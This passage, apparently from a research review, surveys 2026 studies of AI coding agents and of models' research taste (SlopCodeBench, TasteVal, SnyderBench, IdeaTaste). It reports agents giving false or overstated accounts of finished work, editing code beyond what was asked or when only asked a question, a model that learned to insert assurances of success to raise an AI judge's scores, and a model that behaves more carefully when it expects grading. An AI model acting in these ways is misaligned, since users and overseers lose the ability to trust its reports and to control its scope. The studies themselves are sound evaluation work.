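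By contrast, in Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), agents had to rethink and rewrite a document editor's live collaboration system, which kept crashing. Two senior engineers scored 89 and 96, Claude Fable 5 scored 91, and Opus 4.8 scored 63, up from 33.5 for Opus 4.7. This is one project, so Fable 5 may not match senior engineers elsewhere, but the work was largely design.

How often projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, accept agents' work depends on much besides the agents' judgement. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a rejection rate of 46% for fixes that agents proposed, but the most common reason was inactivity. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), maintainers accepted agent-written changes less often than human ones in the same projects, but only when the agent's involvement was disclosed. Maintainers may be stricter with work they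 know came from a machine, or people may supervise disclosed agents less closely.

A maintainer's approval also doesn't guarantee that a change does what the agent claims. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that agents said would make a program faster. Since May 2025, maintainers have accepted between 53% and 69% of them each month, usually quickly and without giving a reason. When the researchers re-ran some of the rejected changes, most of the claimed improvements did not appear. Many of these agents evidently made claims they could have checked, since a program's speed is easy to measure.

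### Building on earlier decisions

Most benchmarks discard an agent's code once they have scored it, so they don't penalize a design that will cause trouble later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) has agents extend their own programs across 36 problems with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching Python code, next adds support for JavaScript and C++, and in the fifth and final stage adds Go, Rust and Java. The agent can pass the first stage whether it scatters Python-specific logic through its program or puts the language-specific parts behind a common interface, but only with the first design will it have to keep rewriting that code as languages are added.

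The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of stages, and no agent solved a whole problem from start to finish. This scoring is strict because one early mistake can count against every later stage. Without the tests carried over from earlier stages, the GPT-5.5 agent passed 28.1% of stages.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how far each program's complexity had piled up in a few overgrown functions. They gave each function f a mass,

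mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where CC(f) is the number of independent paths through the function and SLOC(f) is its length in lines. "Structural erosion" is the share of the total mass in functions with more than ten paths. It rose in 77% of the runs, and on average the agents' programs had twice as much of it as 473 open-source projects. When the researchers told agents to write clean code, the programs started in better condition but deteriorated just as fast.

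Agents can find it harder to build on their own code than on code written by human developers. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving each agent three real maintenance tasks in order. The agent did each later task twice, starting once from the code as human developers had left it and once from its own earlier work. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when starting from their own work. The gap grew to 14 points when the program also had to pass the tests for the earlier tasks.

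Nearly all of this came from the agents' own earlier mistakes. Two thirds of the agents' starting versions already failed an earlier test. When the starting version passed every earlier test and did not already solve the next task, agents scored 2.7 points higher on their own code than on the developers', a difference that could easily be chance.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, got a less comforting result with older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They removed parts of a working program, had an agent fill them in, and kept only versions that passed the existing tests. The same agent then had to fix a further problem, either in its own version or in the human original. It did worse on its own version in 12 of 16 comparisons, by as much as 13.1 points. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors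 explained the gap better than standard measures of complexity, which generally did not explain it.

The studies differ in their models and tasks, but in both the damage seems to come more from small errors in behaviour than from poor structure. An agent can inherit such errors even from code that passes every test. Three tasks are too few to show whether an increasingly tangled program eventually becomes unmanageable, and neither study measured how hard people would find the code to work with.

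### Doing more than the user asked

In *Adversarial Review* (2026), a coding agent had to add one option to a function that writes tables. Working alone, it wrote a 24-line patch that passed the tests. The researchers then added an AI reviewer and an AI critic to question its work. The reviewer raised the possibility that a user might call a related function separately, and the critic did not dismiss this as irrelevant. The agent wrote an extra function and removed an existing setting, and its 32-line patch failed the tests. Review can catch mistakes, but here it gave the agent a plausible reason to do unnecessary work.

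*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) measured unneeded edits in 7,660 successful solutions by 18 recent models. The researchers undid each block of changes in turn and counted it as unneeded if the program still passed its tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation, which a maintainer might welcome. On average, 11% of an agent's blocks of code were unneeded, compared with about 14% of a developer's.

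By this measure, agents over-edit slightly less than developers. But tests don't cover some behaviour that developers care about, and when Goel and colleagues added checks for it, the agents came out 4.5 points worse. Those checks use the developer's solution as a reference, so they probably favour the developer. Whether agents or developers over-edit more therefore depends on the choice of ground truth.

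Of the agents' unneeded blocks of code that Goel and colleagues could examine further, 89% changed what the program did, for example by hiding an error on some inputs. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making the fix and almost none while investigating the problem. They had therefore included most of it deliberately, so a tidying step at the end would miss it.

Some agents also treat a question as an instruction. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had an AI system continue 100 real coding sessions in the user's place, asking only how and why questions. Moonshot's Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of the sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When the simulated user asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek V4 Pro built it. Some of the edits changed only comments or documentation, so the rates for changes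 to working code are lower.

A small change in wording can affect whether an agent goes beyond what it was asked to do. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Claude Code took no unrequested actions when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do. When the researchers removed that statement, it took unrequested actions in 17.1% of runs. Permission is a legitimate reason to act differently, so this isn't pure instability. But Claude Code sometimes could not infer the limits of a job from the job itself, which a colleague can usually do.

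An agent may even judge correctly that it should stop and then carry on. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) tested agents by repeatedly asking them to improve code that was already sound. On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it said no change was needed, so anyone relying only on its stated opinion would have overestimated its restraint. Other agents removed code they had added a few turns earlier, or put back code they had deleted, although a repeated request to improve the code was not evidence that it needed changing.

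### Knowing when the work is done

A user who delegates a long task to a coding agent often sees only its final report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 such reports with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. It also classified 339 false or unsupported claims, most of which agents had admitted to when users objected. Of the 339, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved.

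The agents had often done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but had uploaded it to the wrong copy of the project. Another found that a plugin started in 19 milliseconds when connected to a simulated program and told the user it should now start normally, but it still hung with the real program. Both agents had good evidence of something narrower than what they claimed.

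Agents make the same kind of mistake when they explain a fault. One agent investigating silent audio had a reasonable hypothesis that a particular component was not carrying sound, but it presented this as a finding even though no test had isolated that component. Claude handled the crashing training jobs better because it changed one setting at a time until it knew which one was responsible.

Coding agents may be more reliable when they report falling short than when they report success. *AgentSWE* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents. The records contradicted nine of their final reports on building and improving those agents, and all nine were reports of completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure turned out to be wrong. These numbers are small, but they fit Greenblatt's experience that Claude oversold its results but readily admitted omissions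 when asked.

Another AI system can catch many of these false claims if it has a full record of the work. A detector that Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. This works because the detector can check the record to see whether a test ran or where a file went. But it can't tell from the record whether the agent ran enough tests to justify its conclusion unless someone has already decided how many are enough.

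Tang and colleagues found that users objected to agents' work less often per message between February 2025 and April 2026. But a growing share of the remaining problems involved agents ignoring explicit instructions or misreporting their work, while the share involving faulty code shrank. This suggests that agents improved faster at programming than at following instructions and reporting their work accurately. It does not show that they misreported more often, because the overall rate of objections fell.

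Users also did much of the correcting. Only about 9% of the problems were visibly resolved in the logs. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the user objected, and it corrected itself unprompted in only 3%. A low rate of lasting damage in supervised sessions is therefore weak evidence about what would happen without supervision.

### What tests can train

Developers can train a coding agent by having it attempt a task many times, running the tests after each attempt, and adjusting the model to make whatever led to a pass more likely. A model in training can get thousands of pieces of feedback in a day, while a researcher may get only a few on their taste in a year. This training also improves the agent's judgement, because passing the tests on a difficult task requires it to decide which file to read first, which explanation of a fault to try, and when to abandon a fix that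 isn't working. The skill Claude showed in the training-jobs incident is what one would expect such practice to produce.

When agents are trained to pass tests, they get no feedback on decisions that don't affect the results. A search tool that works only for Python earns the same reward as one that will be easy to extend, and an unneeded edit isn't penalised if the tests still pass. Tang and colleagues suggest this is one reason faulty code has declined faster than ignored instructions and false reports. Goel and colleagues found some support for this. On SWE-bench Verified, models that solved more tasks were no better at avoiding unneeded code, and on DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks, they were worse.

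Using an AI judge to reward the qualities that tests miss can backfire. Yang and colleagues mention Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would output. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. A coding agent could likewise learn to write confident reports if its grader gives them higher scores without checking them.

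Tests are also an imperfect ground truth even for the things they cover. OpenAI points out that developers often write a test to check one particular change, so the test may reject other valid solutions. Training on such tests would push a model towards guessing what the original developer did.

Developers can turn some questions of judgement into measurements. They can undo each edit to see whether the program needed it, as Goel and colleagues did, or rerun every earlier test after each change. Rewarding good design is harder, because the developer would have to wait until the agent had extended the program several times, then work out which early decision caused a later failure. The result would also depend on which extensions the developer chose, since the extra work of a flexible design is worthwhile only if the program grows in the expected direction.

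Engineers get even less feedback on other design choices, such as whether a feature is worth maintaining, whether to depend on somebody else's software, and how a program should respond to unexpected data. They may discover the drawbacks of a choice years later, and they rarely see how the alternative would have turned out. In research code, a program that stops when a value is missing wastes an afternoon, but one that fills in a default without warning can pass its tests and produce a convincing result that is wrong.

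## Can AI systems tell which experiments and methods will work?

Machine-learning experiments usually produce a score, but getting it can take hours of computing time, and it varies by chance. Researchers can try only a few of their ideas, so they have to guess which ones will work. By late 2026, the best AI model made these guesses better than experts did on small problems with a quick, reliable score. There is much less evidence about problems where researchers have to work out what would count as progress.

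### Designing experiments to raise a score

The most direct evidence comes from TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn released in October 2026. (It is unrelated to TASTE, which uses experts' preferences as its answer key.) TasteVal has eight tasks typical of AI development, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret so that solutions don't end up in a model's training data, but they published one task that they had not used. In it, the researcher gets about five billion tokens (short pieces of text) from raw web pages in nine languages and has to select 500 million to train a small language model. The score depends on how well that model predicts unseen text in each language. All nine languages count equally, even though only 12 million of the tokens are in Zulu.

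As a sensible baseline, the researcher could first give every language an equal share of the 500 million tokens, filter nothing, and repeat the Zulu and Basque pages until their shares are full. They could then try removing spam and cookie notices, or repeating the Zulu pages less often. None of this takes difficult programming, but there is only enough computing time to try some of the possibilities.

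Claude Opus 4.8 carries out the experiments that the model under test describes. If a description leaves out something important, Opus 4.8 must send it back rather than fill the gap using its own judgement. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one GPU, or after 120 hours overall. During the run, the tested model sees its scores on one set of data, but its final score comes from another set that it never sees.

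Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and had them direct the same coding agent under the same limits. Each expert first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

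The compute multiplier is the computing time the expert took to reach a given score divided by the time the model took. The score used is the lower of the two runs' final scores, and the run that ended there counts as having used its whole 40-hour budget. If the expert finishes at a score the model reached after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes at a score the expert reached after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the ratios with a geometric mean, so being twice as fast on one task cancels out being half as fast on another. They compare very old and very new models with a reference model closer to those models' level, then convert the result.

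Each run performs one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same processor. It doesn't mean that half as many processors would be enough, because extra processors let a researcher run more experiments at once but don't provide more rounds of learning from the results.

The table below gives the results for some of the models. Its last column is scaled so that a deliberately naive solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1.

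| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Best expert attempt | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
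| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that. The final score has doubled only every 14.6 months across the whole period, with no clear acceleration. The two trends can differ this much because scores tend to climb quickly early in a run and then flatten out, and on the flat part a slightly better researcher reaches any given score much sooner. A multiplier of 2.3 means matching the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours, yet Opus 5.5 finished only 14% further above the naive solution than the expert did. The slower trend matters more for anyone who wants better results, not just the same results sooner.

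The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude from task to task, and there are only eight tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one task, so its figure is based on seven. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than the figure for any particular model. METR's tests of public models suggest the same trend. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

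The comparison with experts is demanding in one respect, since a model's average run has to beat the best human attempt. Opus 5.5 was also far cheaper, at $282 per run against $9,123 for an expert. But the best of two or three experts may be much weaker than the best in the field, and most researchers would now use AI to help them plan experiments. The experts also had trouble writing instructions for the coding agent. An automatic monitor rejected 5.6 experiments per run in the best expert attempts, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, usually because the description was too vague. Rejected experiments used no computing time, so they probably wasted the experts' effort more than they lowered their scores.

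Separating design from coding might have held the models back, because they could not see the code. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, almost the same as the 0.84 it got when it only designed the experiments.

### How the models go about it

Older models such as o1 often found one solution that worked and spent the rest of the run adjusting its settings. Newer ones keep finding improvements for longer. After the first 30 hours of a 40-hour run, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved on their best result, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

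More thinking between experiments also seems to help. The multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 rose from 0.58 at its low reasoning setting to 0.97 at its medium one. Jaffe and Sherburn then required Opus 5.0, already at its highest setting, to write 200,000 tokens during an experiment before it could wait idly for the result. It searched the literature more widely and often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. It cancelled 3.4 experiments per run, up from 1.3 in the ordinary setup and closer to the experts' 5.4. The requirement made it an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance.

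The models were worse than the experts at telling a real gain from noise. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

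A model may be able to beat experts while neglecting such a basic check because TasteVal hardly penalizes this kind of mistake. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good versions of a method, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 will look almost two points better than average. Choosing it doesn't lower the final score, because it is as good as the others, and checking it would have used computing time. But if the researcher reports that this version is an improvement, the report is false, and other people may build on it. This matters in safety research, where researchers often run an experiment solely for its finding.

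Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models' solutions were original. They had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 final submissions from 18 models into four classes. "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe, "Composed" ones combined published components, and "Modified" ones changed the structure of at least one component. The fourth class, "Invented", required a component that did not exist in the literature. None of the 540 submissions met that standard, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the models' best runs.

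The experts invented nothing either, which makes this weaker evidence against the models. Of the experts' submissions, 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. A 40-hour project to raise a score seems to reward both people and models for combining known methods well. In better runs, the models were more likely to have combined or modified methods instead of just tuning one. TasteVal therefore can't show whether models would come up with new ideas on problems that need them.

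Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models predict results by showing them 1,173 experiments from earlier runs, along with the scores that came before each one, and asking them to predict the next score. They divided each error by the typical change between scores in that run. Always predicting no change from the previous score gives an average error of 0.61, and random variation makes it impossible to get below about 0.21. The best models' error is roughly halfway between these figures. It has fallen by only about 0.05 a year, even though models have become much faster at finding good solutions. Choosing well may only require a sense of which option is most promising, and on these tasks models can find out within hours that a guess was wrong.

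### Is this research taste or optimisation?

One objection to TasteVal is that it measures skill at improving a given number, which is much narrower than research taste. frmsaul lists it among the benchmarks for automating "number-go-up" work. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), which tests taste through citation prediction, separates strategic taste (choosing which problem to work on) from tactical taste (choosing how to work on it). TasteVal covers only the tactical part. Jaffe and Sherburn largely accept this. They call what they measure "experimental" taste, and think most of the progress has come from "shallow and moderate optimization". *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) mentions the results as evidence about AI's ability to "self-direct research", but people chose every problem and measure of success in TasteVal.

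The objection is right about the scope of the benchmark, but it would be wrong to conclude that the benchmark involves no judgement. Deciding how to use 40 hours of computing time and what to conclude from each result is a large part of an empirical researcher's job. The main question for delegation is how much the models depend on having the score.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on four of the tasks by hiding the score and the data used to calculate it. The models knew somebody would score their work, but not exactly how. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had been able to see their scores, so the lower figures probably understate how well the models would compare with experts working under the same conditions.

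Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled the hidden data it expected. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly. Making a good measure of progress takes research taste, and Opus 5.0, the newer model, was better at it. But even in this version a correct score existed, and the task description gave some idea of what it rewarded, while an alignment researcher studying deception may have no such score.

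Two details make it harder to extend the results to unsupervised work. First, none of the current frontier models' final submissions involved reward hacking (getting a score in a way the task forbade), but Jaffe and Sherburn had designed the tasks and instructions to discourage it. A model might behave differently without those precautions. Second, Fable 5.1 mentioned a "grader" or "verifier" in about half of the 16 runs they checked, and it often chose the stricter reading of a rule in case the grader disqualified it. It might be less careful if it didn't expect its work to be graded.

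Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the parts of taste they did not measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast. Early results from another benchmark, InnovationEval, are less dramatic, and Owen (2026) concludes from them in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

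### Choosing the next step in a real investigation

Most decisions in everyday research have no score. Anthropic tested models on some of these decisions using Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems such as why a model had done poorly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Each model saw only the work up to that point and suggested the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of cases and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%.

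This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview had better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose a good next step 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the comparison includes only moments when the researcher chose badly, the model will still choose well in 60% of them, so it will win most of the comparisons even though the two are equally good. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like, and presents the result mainly as a way to track progress from one model to the next.

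Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. By a rough calculation, a model that wins 64% of comparisons on detours and 20% on everything else would win most comparisons overall only if more than two thirds of moments were detours. Few researchers go wrong that often, so on these figures replacing the researcher's decisions with the model's would probably make the work worse.

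A model could still be useful as an adviser, because a researcher who is about to waste a day may recognise a better suggestion when they see it. But researchers don't know at the time that they are on a detour, and if they followed the model's advice at every step, they would also abandon many good moves.

Because the judge was Claude, it may favour suggestions written the way it would write them or based on assumptions it shares. The 20% figure rules out a judge that always sides with Claude, but a smaller bias could remain. The judge also knew what had happened after the researcher's choice, whereas nobody had tried the model's. When the researcher had taken a detour, the judge was comparing a step it knew had gone badly with an untested one that could still look promising. When the researcher had chosen well, the same knowledge would have counted against the model. Some of the difference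 between 64% and 20% may therefore come from hindsight.

The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview is more informative than either percentage, because both models were tested on the same moments and scored by the same kind of judge. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the 13-point rise is evidence of real progress, but the size of that progress is uncertain. A better test would choose moments at random and carry out both suggestions, which would take far more work than having a judge read them.

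### Learning taste from past results

Published research contains thousands of comparisons between methods, and models can learn from these which kinds of idea tend to work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and had them predict which would do better on a set of benchmarks. The correct answer was the method that had won on most of the benchmarks in a conference paper. At least one method in each of the 1,585 test pairs came out after June 2024, the training data cutoff of their main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

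GPT-4.1 got just under 52% right, even with a tool that found and summarised related papers. After Wen and colleagues trained it further on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs, the system got 77% right.

These percentages are more impressive than they look, because each model saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it picked the winner both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25%. Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, which would be true if the comparison were a judge that guessed once per pair and kept its answer, since that judge would score 50%. But a score near 52% could also reflect some real knowledge combined with a tendency to change the answer when the order changes.

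For comparison, 25 experts on language processing, split into groups of five by topic, voted on 45 of the pairs. The majority was right on 48.9% of them, and the trained system on 64.4%. The scoring favoured the experts, who answered each question only once and so would have got about 50% by guessing. But the system got only seven more pairs right, 29 against 22, and the experts spent only nine minutes per answer on average. The pairs were also unusually hard, since the system did worse on them than on the full test. The results suggest that experts are poor at predicting which methods will work from a short description, but they are weaker evidence that the system is better than an expert who has time to think.

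Wen and colleagues looked for shortcuts that could explain the system's success. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea did not make the system favour that idea. They also had a language model suggest features that the system might be relying on, such as more complex or more specialised methods, and kept 289 that they could test. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when such a feature pointed to the winner and 69% when it pointed to the loser. So the system relies on these features somewhat, but it is usually right even when they are misleading.

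Published papers are also an unusual sample of ideas, because researchers seldom publish methods that failed. Wen and colleagues therefore tried the system on 33 unpublished comparisons from a project in which researchers had spent about 100 hours carrying out each idea. It got 21 right (63.6%). Each comparison was between a new idea and an existing baseline, so always choosing the baseline might also have done well if most of the new ideas failed. This is their most realistic test, but it is too small to show how well the system would do on a research team's next set of proposals.

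A follow-up study found that much smaller models can learn the same skill. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs from Papers with Code, a website that ranked methods by their benchmark results. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on most of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Under the same strict scoring, its accuracy rose from 25% at best to 77.1%. GPT-5, which had no such training, reached 61.1%.

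However, the high score did not carry over to other fields. On 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties, the same trained model got 46% and the best of several trained versions got 49%, compared with 46% for GPT-5. Some of the drop may be because these pairs included ideas with closer results. But the training and test ideas in the main test came from the same rankings and the same years, so the model could have learned which kinds of method were winning on a particular benchmark at the time. Most of the trained versions also did better on the easiest pairs when the newer idea was the winner. Favoring the newer idea works in a field that is improving, but it doesn't help choose between two new ideas.

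The models did learn something more general. When Mule and colleagues tried them on Wen and colleagues' test pairs, the best version got 67% right, well above the 25% expected from coin-flipping but below the 77% that Wen and colleagues' own trained system had reached.

Both studies had trouble getting the models to explain their choices. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the results together with its own written reasoning, keeping only reasoning that had led to a correct answer, and it got 48% right. Mule and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning. Some of their models, which were meant to reason before answering, reached 71% to 73%. One of these stopped writing any reasoning partway through training, and when the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences before each prediction. Another gave superficial reasons, such as an idea being more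 recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. A version first trained on explanations from published papers kept writing coherent ones, but its reward depended on the answer and the format, so the training didn't check whether the reasons were true.

Training on outcomes can clearly improve a model's judgement about which method will score higher. This training needs many past comparisons with clear winners, and few exist for questions such as whether a test of deception measures what researchers are worried about. Relying on the trained model is safest when people still run the experiments it recommends, because a bad prediction then only wastes computing time. Wen and colleagues suggest also using their system to reward another model for proposing good ideas. Since their system somewhat favours complex and specialised methods, a model trained this way could learn to make its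 proposals more complicated without making them work better.

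## Can AI systems choose scientific questions worth asking?

AI systems settled many famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. Mathematicians had already identified these problems as important, so the systems didn't have to decide what was worth solving. A system working on such a problem still has to choose intermediate questions, such as which smaller result to prove first. A computer can check the finished proof, which shows whether those choices led anywhere, but there is no similar check for whether a problem is worth solving.

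TasteVal doesn't test how well models choose questions, since Jaffe and Sherburn gave every model its problem. Other tests from 2026 do, and in those the best models could design convincing studies, but graders thought their questions were less valuable than a leading scholar's. Models were also poor at carrying a question through a whole project.

### A contest with a leading political scientist

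Hall and Myers built a test called SnyderBench around the papers of James Snyder, a prominent political economist who was one of Hall's doctoral advisors. They gave summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers, as examples of good taste, to 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2. Each model then tried 15 times to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics, with an important question and a design that could credibly answer it. The attempts produced more than 260 usable proposals.

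The graders were language models and doctoral candidates in American politics who did not know Snyder's work well. They saw a model's proposal next to a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without being told which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which proposal would teach them more about an important question or mechanism, assuming nobody yet knew the answers.

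GPT-4's designs won only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't separate the effects of the policy from whatever led some states to adopt it. Almost all the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released from January 2026 on beat Snyder's papers on design. These models had learned to look for natural experiments, where something close to chance determines which people or places a policy affects.

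This is a real improvement, but the contest was not entirely fair to Snyder. Many of the papers are decades old. Snyder also had to find existing data and make the study work, while a proposal can assume that the data are available and nothing will go wrong.

The recent models mostly lost on the value of the question. The comparison was a hard one, because Snyder's highly cited papers are the best of a long career, while the models' entries included whatever they wrote on each attempt. Many political scientists would probably lose to Snyder too, so the result doesn't show how the models compare with anyone less accomplished than a leading scholar.

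The human graders also showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better. Graders can agree no more often than chance and still favour Snyder overall. Suppose two graders each prefer Snyder's question in 70% of pairs, but in effect pick those pairs at random. They will agree on 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²), which is the rate expected by chance.

If that is what happened, SnyderBench can compare two large groups of questions, but it can't identify a good individual question, which someone choosing a project needs to do. The grades would also be a poor training signal, because a model rewarded for pleasing one grader would learn little that the next grader would endorse.

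Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question is a meaningful concept in a field like politics. They suggest it may be what the economist Alex Imas might call a relational good, something people value because a human made it. The graders didn't know which proposals came from a human, so this could explain the models' losses only if the graders could guess. A simpler possibility is that graders have firm but different views about what matters in politics. Showing the same graders the same pairs a few weeks later would help settle this, because graders with firm views would repeat their choices more often than graders who were choosing at random.

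### Comparing proposals with what researchers did next

Another way to judge proposals is to see whether researchers went on to do something similar. In IdeaTaste, Zhong and colleagues collected more than 90,000 proposals from six models in four areas of computer science and compared them with papers from 2026. They measured how much a proposal and a paper drew on the same earlier literature. They also had a language model compare the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. They gave more weight to agreement on parts where papers rarely agree, such as the research plan.

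Zhong and colleagues measured the human level by comparing the 2026 papers with one another. Even human papers seldom resemble each other closely, and these scored only 11% to 14% on ideas, depending on the area. The models reached on average about 18% of the human level for ideas, and about 26% of it for choice of literature. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals brought them only slightly closer.

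The models' choices matched those of researchers much more often on what to study and why than on how to study it. One of the human papers concerned language models that contain many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them at a time. Fetching an expert that isn't already in fast memory is slow. The researchers retrained the component that selects experts to favour recently used ones. Qwen3.8-27B, a model from Alibaba, identified the same problem but proposed keeping the selection unchanged and predicting which experts would be needed, so that they could be loaded early. This solution isn't obviously worse than the researchers' one.

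This can be consistent with SnyderBench, even though models there did better on design than on questions, because IdeaTaste measures agreement and SnyderBench measures graders' opinions of quality. A model can work on the same broad problem as everyone else without finding the most valuable question within it, and it can propose a good design that nobody else has used. IdeaTaste also tested mostly small or inexpensive models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, while the models that beat Snyder on design were among the most capable available.

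Tests of this kind can also reward vagueness. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with IdeaForecastBench, the benchmark they introduce in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* A model reads about recent work on one of 52 machine-learning topics and proposes five ideas. A judge then looks for matching papers from roughly the next four months and scores each candidate paper on its problem, its method and how specifically it realises the idea. Li and colleagues repeated this at 12 monthly cutoff dates, for 624 tests in all.

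When GPT-4.1 worked from up to 20 recent abstracts, its forecasts matched at least one later paper in 49% of the tests. This rose to 76% when it worked from a one-paragraph summary of up to 60 papers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, got 57% and 95% in the same two conditions. Li and colleagues don't treat the 95% as a measure of skill at predicting science. They assessed 832 of the forecasts without looking at the outcomes and found that Qwen2.5's were broader. With an average of 313 later papers available for each test, a broad forecast has a good chance of matching one. Breadth may not be the whole explanation, since Qwen2.5 kept its lead in several comparisons under a stricter matching rule.

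### How much help does a model need to reach an idea?

*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measures how much help a model needs to arrive at the central idea of a particular later paper.

The procedure resembles the game Twenty Questions. The model writes a multiple-choice question, such as which field the idea belongs to, and assigns a probability to each answer. A guide, a second model that is given a summary of the target paper, selects an answer. The model then receives a penalty of −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it assigned to that answer. A probability of one in two adds one bit, and one in eight adds three. Eventually the model submits an idea, and a judge decides whether it has the same central object and mechanism as the target. If the judge accepts the idea only some of the time, the model receives an extra penalty.

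Wen, Ma and Liang illustrate this with ResNet, a well-known design for neural networks that recognise images. In their simplified example, the model gives computer vision a probability of 0.30, so that answer carries 1.74 bits of information. After two more answers the total is 7.38 bits, and the model proposes the right idea.

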